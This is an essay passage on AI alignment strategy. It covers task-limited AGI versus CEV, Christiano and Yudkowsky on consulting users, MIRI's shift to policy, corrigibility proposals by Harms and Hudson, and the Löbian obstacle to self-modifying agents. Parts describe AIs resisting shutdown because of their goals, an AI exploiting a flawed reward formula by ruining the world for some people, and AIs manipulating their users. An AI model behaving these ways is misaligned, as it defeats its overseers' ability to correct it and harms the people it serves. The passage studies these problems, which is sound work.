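If the users ask a task-limited system for a cure for cancer, nobody has to settle the disputes about happiness and population or decide whose volition counts. A utilitarian and a Catholic bishop can want the same drug for different reasons. Avoiding so much philosophy is the best argument for building a task-limited system first.

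But the users also want no bad side effects, and "bad" is a moral word. Yudkowsky hopes to replace it with "large". The AI would avoid unnecessary effects of every kind and tell its users about any large ones it expected. Yet curing cancer would have enormous effects, since millions of people would live longer. An AI that took its instructions too literally might cancel these out by making sure just as many people died of something else. Or it might freeze everything within reach so that nothing changed. Someone has to tell it which changes are the point of the task and which don't matter, and that requires some knowledge of what people care about.

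Yudkowsky replies that the rule can err on the side of caution. An AI that asks about ten harmless effects wastes some time, but nobody has to find the exact boundary between harm and mere change. This seems right for curing cancer, but it works less well for a pivotal act, whose purpose is to have a huge effect on people who haven't agreed to it.

The AI's models of people might also matter morally. It might simulate people to guess what its users mean or how patients would behave, and a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might be conscious. The AI could then create and delete suffering people while calculating, which Yudkowsky calls *mindcrime*. One remedy on Arbital is a "behaviorist genie", which is allowed to understand matter in great depth but must model human minds barely or not at all. Builders could then leave open which computations are conscious, as long as they set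 the limit on modeling well below any plausible threshold for consciousness. The drawback is that the AI would understand its users poorly. CEV can't use this remedy because it works by modeling people.

The users must also choose the task. Few people would object to a cure for cancer, but with a pivotal act a small group would stop everyone else's AI projects based on its present opinions. This is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's 2004 argument that programmers have no special right to decide the future. The best defence is that the users would still decide one matter but leave the rest open, whereas a badly built sovereign might settle everything for ever.

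That defence assumes that the users then give up their power. Arbital describes the temptation to keep that power as the obvious disadvantage of a task AGI. With a sovereign, the temptation comes mainly during development, when the programmers may not yet have any special power over others. With a task AGI, users face it every time they use the system, and because the system obeys them, it doesn't protect anyone else from them. Leaving CEV to a second project therefore means trusting the people who control the task AGI to carry it out.

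### Taking orders or predicting them

In an exchange under the Arbital page, Christiano questioned whether following orders safely is an easier problem. He favoured an "act-based" agent, which can predict what its user would say and act on the prediction instead of asking. His first objection to task AGI was the amount of human work it could require. If people must take part in every medium- or long-term decision and need AI advisers to decide well, and those advisers also need human decisions, the work could grow exponentially.

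Yudkowsky asked Christiano to compare two machines. One takes short-term orders, avoids unnecessary effects, describes its plans and waits for people to check them. The other, a "sovereign", runs something like CEV and decides everything alone. Yudkowsky argued that the first raises far fewer problems that are "dangerous and philosophically fraught", and he suspected that Christiano thought such problems less dangerous than he did. But he was less certain than he often sounds, putting the chance that a sovereign is much harder at more than 50%. He also allowed that almost all the difficulty might lie in getting an AI to do anything you specify, in which case a sovereign would be only about 1% harder.

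Christiano replied that he had been comparing task AGIs with act-based agents, not with sovereigns. He doubted that an AI could obey an instruction like "do no harm" without predicting what its user would call harm, and he thought an AI that could predict that could also predict the user's orders. Yudkowsky answered that a cautious AI could make a burrito without any idea what people would think about the long-term impact of AI burrito-making on society.

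Christiano then suggested modifying any safe task AGI so that, whenever it would consult a human, it usually predicts the answer and only occasionally asks. He argued that this "pseudo-genie" can fail catastrophically only if the original would also have failed or if a prediction is wrong. If the humans behave sensibly, the prediction would have to be obviously and badly wrong to cause a catastrophe. An AI doesn't need a complete theory of human value to predict that its users won't order their own deaths. He set aside the real difficulty that the AI might think it was in a simulation and predict bizarre answers.

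Yudkowsky mostly accepted the weaker claim, but he expected that the AIs people ought to build first would be too poor at prediction for it to help. For example, suppose a person can look into ten barrels and the AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The AI then predicts "red" for the tenth, which holds white balls. The person finds this mistake absurd, but it was a reasonable guess from the AI's evidence. Human moral judgements may also depend on things that earlier answers never revealed. Errors could add up too. If a person would raise a vital objection in only one round out of a hundred, the AI can reasonably predict silence in each round, but it would then miss the objection entirely.

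The barrels example is a good argument for continuing to ask people. It also raises a problem for the burrito example, because an AI that can't foresee what people will mind has to report nearly every large effect, which is the drawback that worried Christiano. That drawback matters less for a machine that performs one pivotal act and stops than for one that helps run the world for decades. Neither man had experiments to settle how well such an AI would predict people. Christiano thought their practical disagreements came more from different approaches to research than from different levels of optimism.

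### What MIRI advises now

By November 2017 the task route was MIRI's official plan. Someone would build an aligned AGI with the minimum abilities needed to end the period of acute danger, and humanity would use the stable period afterwards to think about its long-term future. MIRI had also begun new research, mostly in private, on AI designs that would be easier to align. In December 2020 it reported that this work had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand far more about it.

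Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, explained its thesis in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded that October. Evolution shaped humans to spread their genes by giving them a taste for things like sex and sugar, and humans then invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. People understand what evolution selected them for and don't care. An AI trained to earn approval might likewise understand what its makers wanted and still pursue something else.

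*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a reply to this line of argument, accepts that alien motives would be disastrous in an AI that pursued long-term goals as hard as possible. It argues that nobody needs to build such an AI, especially at the intermediate levels of ability where AI could first help with safety research. This resembles the old case for task AGI, which MIRI's critics now make more confidently than MIRI does.

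Yudkowsky's remark that there is "negative room" for "luxury targets like CEV" belongs to this later, gloomier period. A reader quoted it under *What Values May an AI Learn*, an introduction to alignment from January 2026, though the remark may be older. His standard for a modest target was to have an AGI put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and do nothing else of consequence. He called this much easier than CEV but still expected the builders to fail at it. Although Yudkowsky ranks the task route above CEV, MIRI no longer recommends it as a plan and advises against building either.

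A halt would not by itself make CEV safe to attempt. In his 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky added that humans at their present level of intelligence probably shouldn't try CEV, even with a long time to deliberate. This suggests making people more intelligent first, which he has favoured as a use of the time a halt would provide. In the older plan, a task AGI might have helped with this, for example by scanning a human brain and running a faithful, sane simulation of it. Without the AGI, biologists would have to do the work.

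Harms still works on the idea of an obedient first AGI, in his own research programme rather than MIRI's. He proposes to train an AI to be corrigible and to give it no other goal. Earlier designs combined corrigibility with a useful aim such as curing cancer, which gave the AI a reason to resist shutdown. Removing that aim should remove the conflict. Harms also hopes that a near miss would be recoverable, because an AI that was 90% corrigible might help people fix the remaining 10%. He nevertheless calls the plan extremely dangerous and would much rather slow AI down. The host of *AI Corrigibility Debate* described it to him as the "least bad thing a company like Anthropic could do".

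*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) describes experiments to test the proposal. One would compare ways for the AI to store what it knows about the person in charge, such as a written prompt, an external database or the model's own weights. At the time of the interview, Harms knew of essentially no experimental work on the idea.

His attempt at a formula went badly. He wanted to reward the AI for giving people power, which in a simplified form he measured as the average of

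v(f(w, v)) − v(f(w, w)).

Here v and w are two randomly chosen sets of values, and f(a, b) is the outcome the AI produces for someone whose real values are a but who acts on values b. The formula scores both outcomes by v. Harms expected the AI to maximise the first term by obeying people, with the second term serving only as a baseline. But the AI can score higher by obeying people whose actions don't match their real values and ruining the world for people whose actions do. The ruined worlds lower the term the formula subtracts, so the score rises. When v and w are the same, the two terms cancel. Since real people mostly act on their real values, the AI would ruin the real world. Harms withdrew the formula, and noted that none of the researchers who had read it seemed to have spotted the problem.

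Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes the opposite approach and keeps the useful goal. An AI normally resists changes to its goals because they would reduce the reward it expects under its current ones. Hudson's AI considers only the current step and chooses each action by predicting the reward it would get if it could block all such changes without giving up any reward. Because the prediction already assumes this, the AI gains nothing by actually blocking a change. The method produced corrigible behaviour in small grid-based simulations and, through prompts, in language models. The results are encouraging, but Yudkowsky worries about what happens when an AI becomes far more capable than those tested.

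Both designs still have to answer the old question of how informing people differs from manipulating them. An AI that defers to its users could get its way by changing what they want, and Harms considers drawing this distinction the hardest part of corrigibility. CEV needs the same distinction when it extrapolates people. A task AGI could avoid some of the difficulty by modelling its users very little, but then it would be worse at noticing when it had misled them.

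## The philosophy MIRI says must come first

Although Yudkowsky told AI builders to leave trolley problems alone, he and MIRI spent years on other philosophical questions. They asked how an agent should choose when someone has already predicted its choice, how confident it should be in a mathematical statement it hasn't had time to prove, and whether it can trust its own reasoning.

The two positions are consistent if ethics concerns which goal to give a machine and the other questions concern whether it will keep any goal. Someone who wants a cure for cancer and someone who wants CEV both need the machine to keep the goal it was given. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that programmers shouldn't give an AI "a bag of things" they happen to favour, such as socialism or making people happy, but do need to understand the AI deeply enough to guarantee that its values survive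 a billion changes to its own code. The guarantee would cover how the AI searches for actions, not what happens in the world afterwards.

### Executable philosophy

Yudkowsky calls his way of working on such questions "executable philosophy", and Arbital's *Executable philosophy* gives two motives for it. The first is that a useful analysis should contain only ideas that could go into a program a computer can execute. The second is that AI builders need adequate answers within years or decades, while philosophers often take centuries, so "executable" also has the business sense of getting things done.

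The first motive rules out instructions like "make good moves", which give a chess program nothing to compute. A twenty-page paper that explains good moves as better moves has the same fault. The opposite mistake is to reduce a good move to one thing a computer can measure, such as control of the centre of the board.

Yudkowsky asks what the brain is computing when it produces the feeling of free will. This question has an answer, because something in the brain produces that feeling. Philosophers usually ask whether free will is compatible with determinism, the view that earlier causes fix every event, but that question may have no answer, since "free will" may not mean anything coherent. To answer Yudkowsky's question, it isn't enough to say that the feeling evolved because it was useful in social life, which gives a cause for the feeling but doesn't describe how it works. The explanation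 is complete when the confusion is gone. One test is whether you could now write an AI that would be confused in the same way.

To save time, Yudkowsky also takes it as settled that the world is entirely physical and that a computer could in principle do anything human thought does. He complains that academics keep such disputes open partly because disputes produce publications. A commenter on the page objected that few professional philosophers ask what goodness is "made out of", and saw nothing wrong with defining terms and weighing arguments. The commenter also wondered how anyone would turn a question about when one thing is part of another into a question about AI. These objections are fair against Yudkowsky's description of academic philosophy but weaker against his method.

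The method seems to suit free will better than ethics. Once you know why free will is puzzling, there may be nothing left to decide. But if you learned exactly which brain process makes you uneasy about both sides of a dispute over population size, you would still have to tell the machine what to do. Yudkowsky needs extrapolated volition to determine what that should be.

### Making a goal stick

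Agent foundations was MIRI's attempt to do this kind of philosophy in mathematics. It covered decision theory, reasoning under logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts that would take too much computation to work out), and how an agent reasons about itself and its successors. The aim was to understand goals and self-modification well enough to keep a chosen goal in place, though this work does not determine which goal to choose.

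Researchers often gave their imaginary agents unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky defended this with another chess example. A computer with unlimited power could play perfectly by searching every possible game. Knowing this is far from enough to build Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, but he argued that anyone who can't even describe the unlimited player is too confused about chess to build a limited one.

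In his 2004 paper on CEV, Yudkowsky called keeping a goal fixed through self-modification "relatively straightforward" in theory. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), he and Marcello Herreshoff found a serious difficulty in the most direct way of doing it. They consider an agent that builds a successor like itself, which builds another, like tiles repeating a pattern.

They wanted something like mathematical proof at each step because small risks add up. Suppose an AI changes its code a billion times, and each change has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of ruining its goal. The chance that the goal survives is

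(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹) ≈ 0.37.

Testing could hardly get the risk per change even that low. But a proof is as reliable as its axioms, so if the axioms are true, the thousandth proof is as safe as the first.

### The Löbian obstacle

Let T be a system of axioms and rules of proof. The parent agent takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a successor that uses the same T and follows the same rule. The successor will be cleverer, so the parent can't predict its actions and check them one at a time. The parent has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.

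Write □φ for "T proves φ". The parent knows that the successor will take an action only if □(the action is safe). To conclude that the action really is safe, it needs the rule

□φ → φ,

which means that if T proves something, it is true. An agent that already relies on T might be expected to accept this. But the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove the rule for a statement φ only if T can prove φ itself.

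The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Logicians can construct a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then φ":

L ↔ (□L → φ).

Suppose T proves L. Then T proves □L → φ, because that is what L means. T can also verify its proof of L, so it proves □L, and therefore φ. T can formalize this argument, so it proves □L → □φ. If T also has the trusting rule, □φ → φ, then it proves □L → φ, which is L. So T proves L, and by the first part of the argument it proves φ.

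The argument works for any statement φ, including "erasing the goal is safe". An agent that trusted its own proofs in general could prove every action safe, so its safety rule would not rule out any action.

The parent could avoid this problem by using a stronger system than its successor, with an extra axiom stating that whatever T proves is true. But the successor would then have to give its own successor an even weaker system, and the trust could last for only a finite number of generations.

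Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to stop the decline, both rather strange. The first is an endless series of systems in which system number n trusts the next one provided that n isn't the code for a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. An agent can check this condition for any particular number, but it stays consistent because it can't prove the condition for all of them. Unfortunately, the agent also ends up believing that standard set theory contains a contradiction.

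The second adds an unknown whole number, k. As long as k is above zero, the agent may believe whatever the system proves, with k replaced by k − 1. If the successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, the parent can conclude that it is safe for at least k − 1. Someone outside the system can see that k can be any size, so the chain can be any length. But it is unclear what k would mean to the agent.

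The paper leaves open the cases closest to a real machine, which are agents that reason with probabilities and agents with limited computing power.

Keeping a goal fixed should be much easier for a task AGI than for a sovereign, which is the kind of comparison Yudkowsky recommends on Arbital. An AI that paints a car doesn't need to rewrite itself a billion times, and people could inspect the few changes it did need. It is less clear that builders could limit an AI powerful enough for a pivotal act to a few changes.

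### Was it the right philosophy?

In the discussion of the paper, a critic called Jonah guessed there might be 10¹⁰ equally plausible models of a future AI, and saw no reason to think this one would matter. He suggested that someone could just as well model a self-improving AI on the Chinese economy. Yudkowsky replied that he would welcome a paper showing how one economy could build another while preserving the prices of the things people ultimately value. He argued that a precise model is useful even when it's wrong, because people can then state exactly what it fails to do.

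Another sceptic pointed out that evolution had produced humans without anyone solving Löb's problem. A defender of the research replied that evolution never needed humans to keep a goal with extremely high reliability through a very long series of rewrites. This seems right, but it means the problem matters only for an AI that does need to keep a goal that reliably. In the comments under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, one of the researchers denied that the Löb problem was "carved upon the tombstones of worlds". They valued it as a difficulty they could state exactly and start to fix.

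A more basic disagreement was about whether builders need this kind of rigour at all. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed it with the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei in October 2013, in a meeting recorded in *A conversation about MIRI strategy* by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that later funded MIRI. Yudkowsky said that he trusted statistics when the next case came from the same distribution as the earlier ones. But he argued that a superintelligence would work in conditions that no test had covered, and he doubted that testing could establish even a 90% chance that it would behave.

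Steinhardt thought researchers could add safety to a design later if they had done enough technical work on how to do it. He also compared AI to the brain, which keeps working after damage because no single part makes its decisions. Yudkowsky answered that brains do break, and that people can't edit their own code. Amodei asked about a vision system that had learned from data and that nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky was basically happy to put such a system in a safe AI, but he was frightened of a learned component that decided how the AI should change itself.

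Open Philanthropy's staff remained doubtful. In 2017 the person leading its technical AI safety work estimated a 20% chance that this research, if it matured, would significantly help people build the first advanced AI safely. This person was doubtful partly because they had found no real AI system that a complete set of axioms had helped to design or repair, and partly because few AI researchers strongly supported the work. They lowered the estimate to about 10% after allowing for other safety research, especially the idea of training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. They also thought MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, so it may have been good philosophy that engineers couldn't use, even though MIRI's method was meant to produce ideas that programmers can run.

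Yudkowsky himself lost hope of solving the problem this way in time. When someone asked him, in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, how he would redirect researchers if he had complete control, the first answer that came to him was "I don't know". MIRI parted with its agent foundations team in 2024. That September Jessica Taylor, who had worked on these problems at MIRI, published a critique, *Executable philosophy as a failed totalizing meta-worldview*. She thought the researchers had made some progress but had come nowhere near a complete theory. The outcome counts most against Yudkowsky's second motive, the hope of answers within years or decades.

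Some of the work continues elsewhere. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that reason with probabilities. Stuart Armstrong had pointed out that Löb's theorem doesn't block such agents from trusting their successors, but he hadn't shown that they would. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results for agents that maximise expected utility, using versions of updateless decision theory. Roughly, an updateless agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation.

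### Dai's longer list

Wei Dai, who also rejected Yudkowsky's metaethics, thought MIRI faced far more philosophical problems than it could handle. An AI meant to make the best possible use of the universe would need a full moral theory, which seems to depend on the philosophy of mind, consciousness and much else. In *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013), he describes three ways for builders to deal with this difficulty.

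The builders could solve every philosophical problem first and write the answers into the machine, an approach Dai calls normative AI. This looks hopeless because philosophers make slow progress, and the builders would also have to foresee every such problem the AI might meet until the end of the universe.

The AI's builders could have it consult the minds of human philosophers without understanding how those minds do philosophy. Dai calls this a black-box approach, and CEV seems to be an example, since it relies on what people would conclude. The builders would have trouble testing a process they don't understand. The AI might also need superhuman abilities before it could consult its philosophers properly, and it could do great harm in the meantime.

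They could also take the white-box approach, which is to work out what philosophical reasoning is and program that. The study of philosophical reasoning is called metaphilosophy. Dai found the white-box approach the most promising of the three, mainly because so few people had tried it and failed.

One commenter doubted that the white-box approach was possible, and gave an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit showed that some plausible assumptions lead to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, happy one. Philosophers then looked for a way to avoid this conclusion because it offended their values, though they had found no error in the logic. If philosophy works like that, a program would already need human values to do it well, but the builders hoped the program would help them find those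 values.

Dai concluded that people probably couldn't solve these problems reliably until they became significantly more intelligent. Yudkowsky's view in 2013 was very different, but his later warning that present-day humans shouldn't attempt CEV is closer to Dai's.

### The argument with Yudkowsky

The researcher Carl Shulman had suggested that a small, careful team could adopt "very high standards of proof" and abandon any design it couldn't show to be safe. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013), Dai asked how a team could meet such a standard in philosophy, where hardly any major problem has a solution everyone accepts. The team's assumptions might govern the future forever.

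Someone objected that solved problems stop counting as philosophy, so philosophy's record looks worse than it is. Physics and biology, for example, began as parts of philosophy. Dai replied that the problems that stopped counting as philosophy tended to be ones whose solutions people could check by proof or experiment, and that the problems facing AI builders didn't look checkable in that way.

Yudkowsky asked whether Dai agreed that the true answers would fit on a page or less once the confusion was gone. He wasn't much troubled by philosophers' failure to agree about free will, because their way of thinking seemed completely different from his. The writer Gary Drescher had reached the same solution to free will as Yudkowsky, who would have been more worried if Drescher had then spent decades failing to solve another of these problems.

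Dai answered that a short answer can be very hard to find. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, has a one-word answer but is notoriously difficult. He was afraid that Yudkowsky would solve the philosophical problems "incorrectly while thinking that [he had] solved them correctly", not that he would fail and waste his donors' money. Highly capable people had proposed Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of learning from evidence, without noticing the problems that others found later.

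Dai has the stronger argument here. Under executable philosophy, people are supposed to stop when they no longer feel confused, but a wrong answer can end their confusion too if it satisfies them. Arbital recommends looking for lingering dissatisfaction and asking whether the solution leaves out the interesting part of the problem. These checks are sensible, but the person making them is the same person who may be mistaken.

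### How long the questions can wait

Christiano asked Dai to name one hard philosophical problem that people must solve before they build human-level AI, and to explain why they must. Dai said he couldn't pick one because the answer depended on the AI's design. He said there might be many possible designs, but he thought each would bring hard problems of its own.

This answer is weak because it makes a claim about designs nobody has thought of yet. Dai did have a fair example from Christiano's own approach, which was to keep humans in control while they went on thinking. An advanced AI inevitably affects which options people see and what they choose, so it is unclear what "in control" means. Christiano replied that people can often achieve something without being able to define it. Harms ran into much the same problem when he tried to separate informing people from manipulating them.

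They also disagreed about whether an AI could safely serve someone whose philosophy it didn't share. Christiano asked Dai to imagine working for a superintelligent alien with very different values, and suggested that Dai could serve its interests almost as well as his own. Dai agreed, as long as he remained less intelligent than the alien. But he said that if the alien made him much smarter, he might decide he understood its values well enough to act without asking, and be disastrously wrong about some fine point. Christiano expected he would notice this danger in advance and warn the alien. He conceded that with no time pressure the safest course "would not involve AI at all".

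In a later exchange, Dai asked how much time a limited AI would give humanity to think. Christiano guessed that humanity could do many centuries' worth of thinking, at its present rate, before it really needed the right answers. He estimated that philosophical mistakes over the next few hundred years of such thinking would reduce the future's value by perhaps 5%, and called his figures wild guesses. Dai was more worried. He suspected that mistaken ideas about how much distant strangers and future people matter had contributed to the great powers building huge nuclear arsenals with poor safeguards. Christiano thought better philosophy would have reduced that danger only very slightly.

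Christiano measured time by how much thinking gets done, and fast AIs could do centuries of thinking in a few calendar years. The delay would help human philosophers only if they could think faster too, or if the AIs did good philosophy for them. Dai also feared that AIs which kept consulting people would lose out to fully independent ones in war, trade and the settlement of space. Christiano expected consulting people to put AIs at only a tiny disadvantage, below 1%. Yudkowsky's plan avoids that competition because the pivotal act would stop the rival projects.

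By 2023 Dai was wondering why almost nobody had joined him. *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* describes the views of four unnamed people he knew. One expected the first aligned AI to copy human minds into computers quickly and let the copies do the philosophy. Another had an unpublished idea that they were fairly sure would work but were too busy to discuss. The third kept the subject at the back of their mind, and the fourth thought it important but was better suited to other work. One commenter told Dai that philosophy goes wrong without constant contact with the world, and that he would learn more from starting a company. The commenter also expected everyone to die soon unless people made rapid progress on more urgent problems. Dai replied that, selfishly, he was a bit more scared of surviving into a dystopia run by an AI aligned only in some narrow technical sense.

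More recently, Dai talked about metaphilosophy with Fin Moorhouse in an interview for Forethought, a group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. They discussed whether AIs' philosophical and strategic judgement will inevitably lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. Dai's 2013 argument gives a reason to expect a lag. A computer can run a program or check a proof, and developers can use the result to train the next model, but nobody has a comparable test for a philosophical argument.
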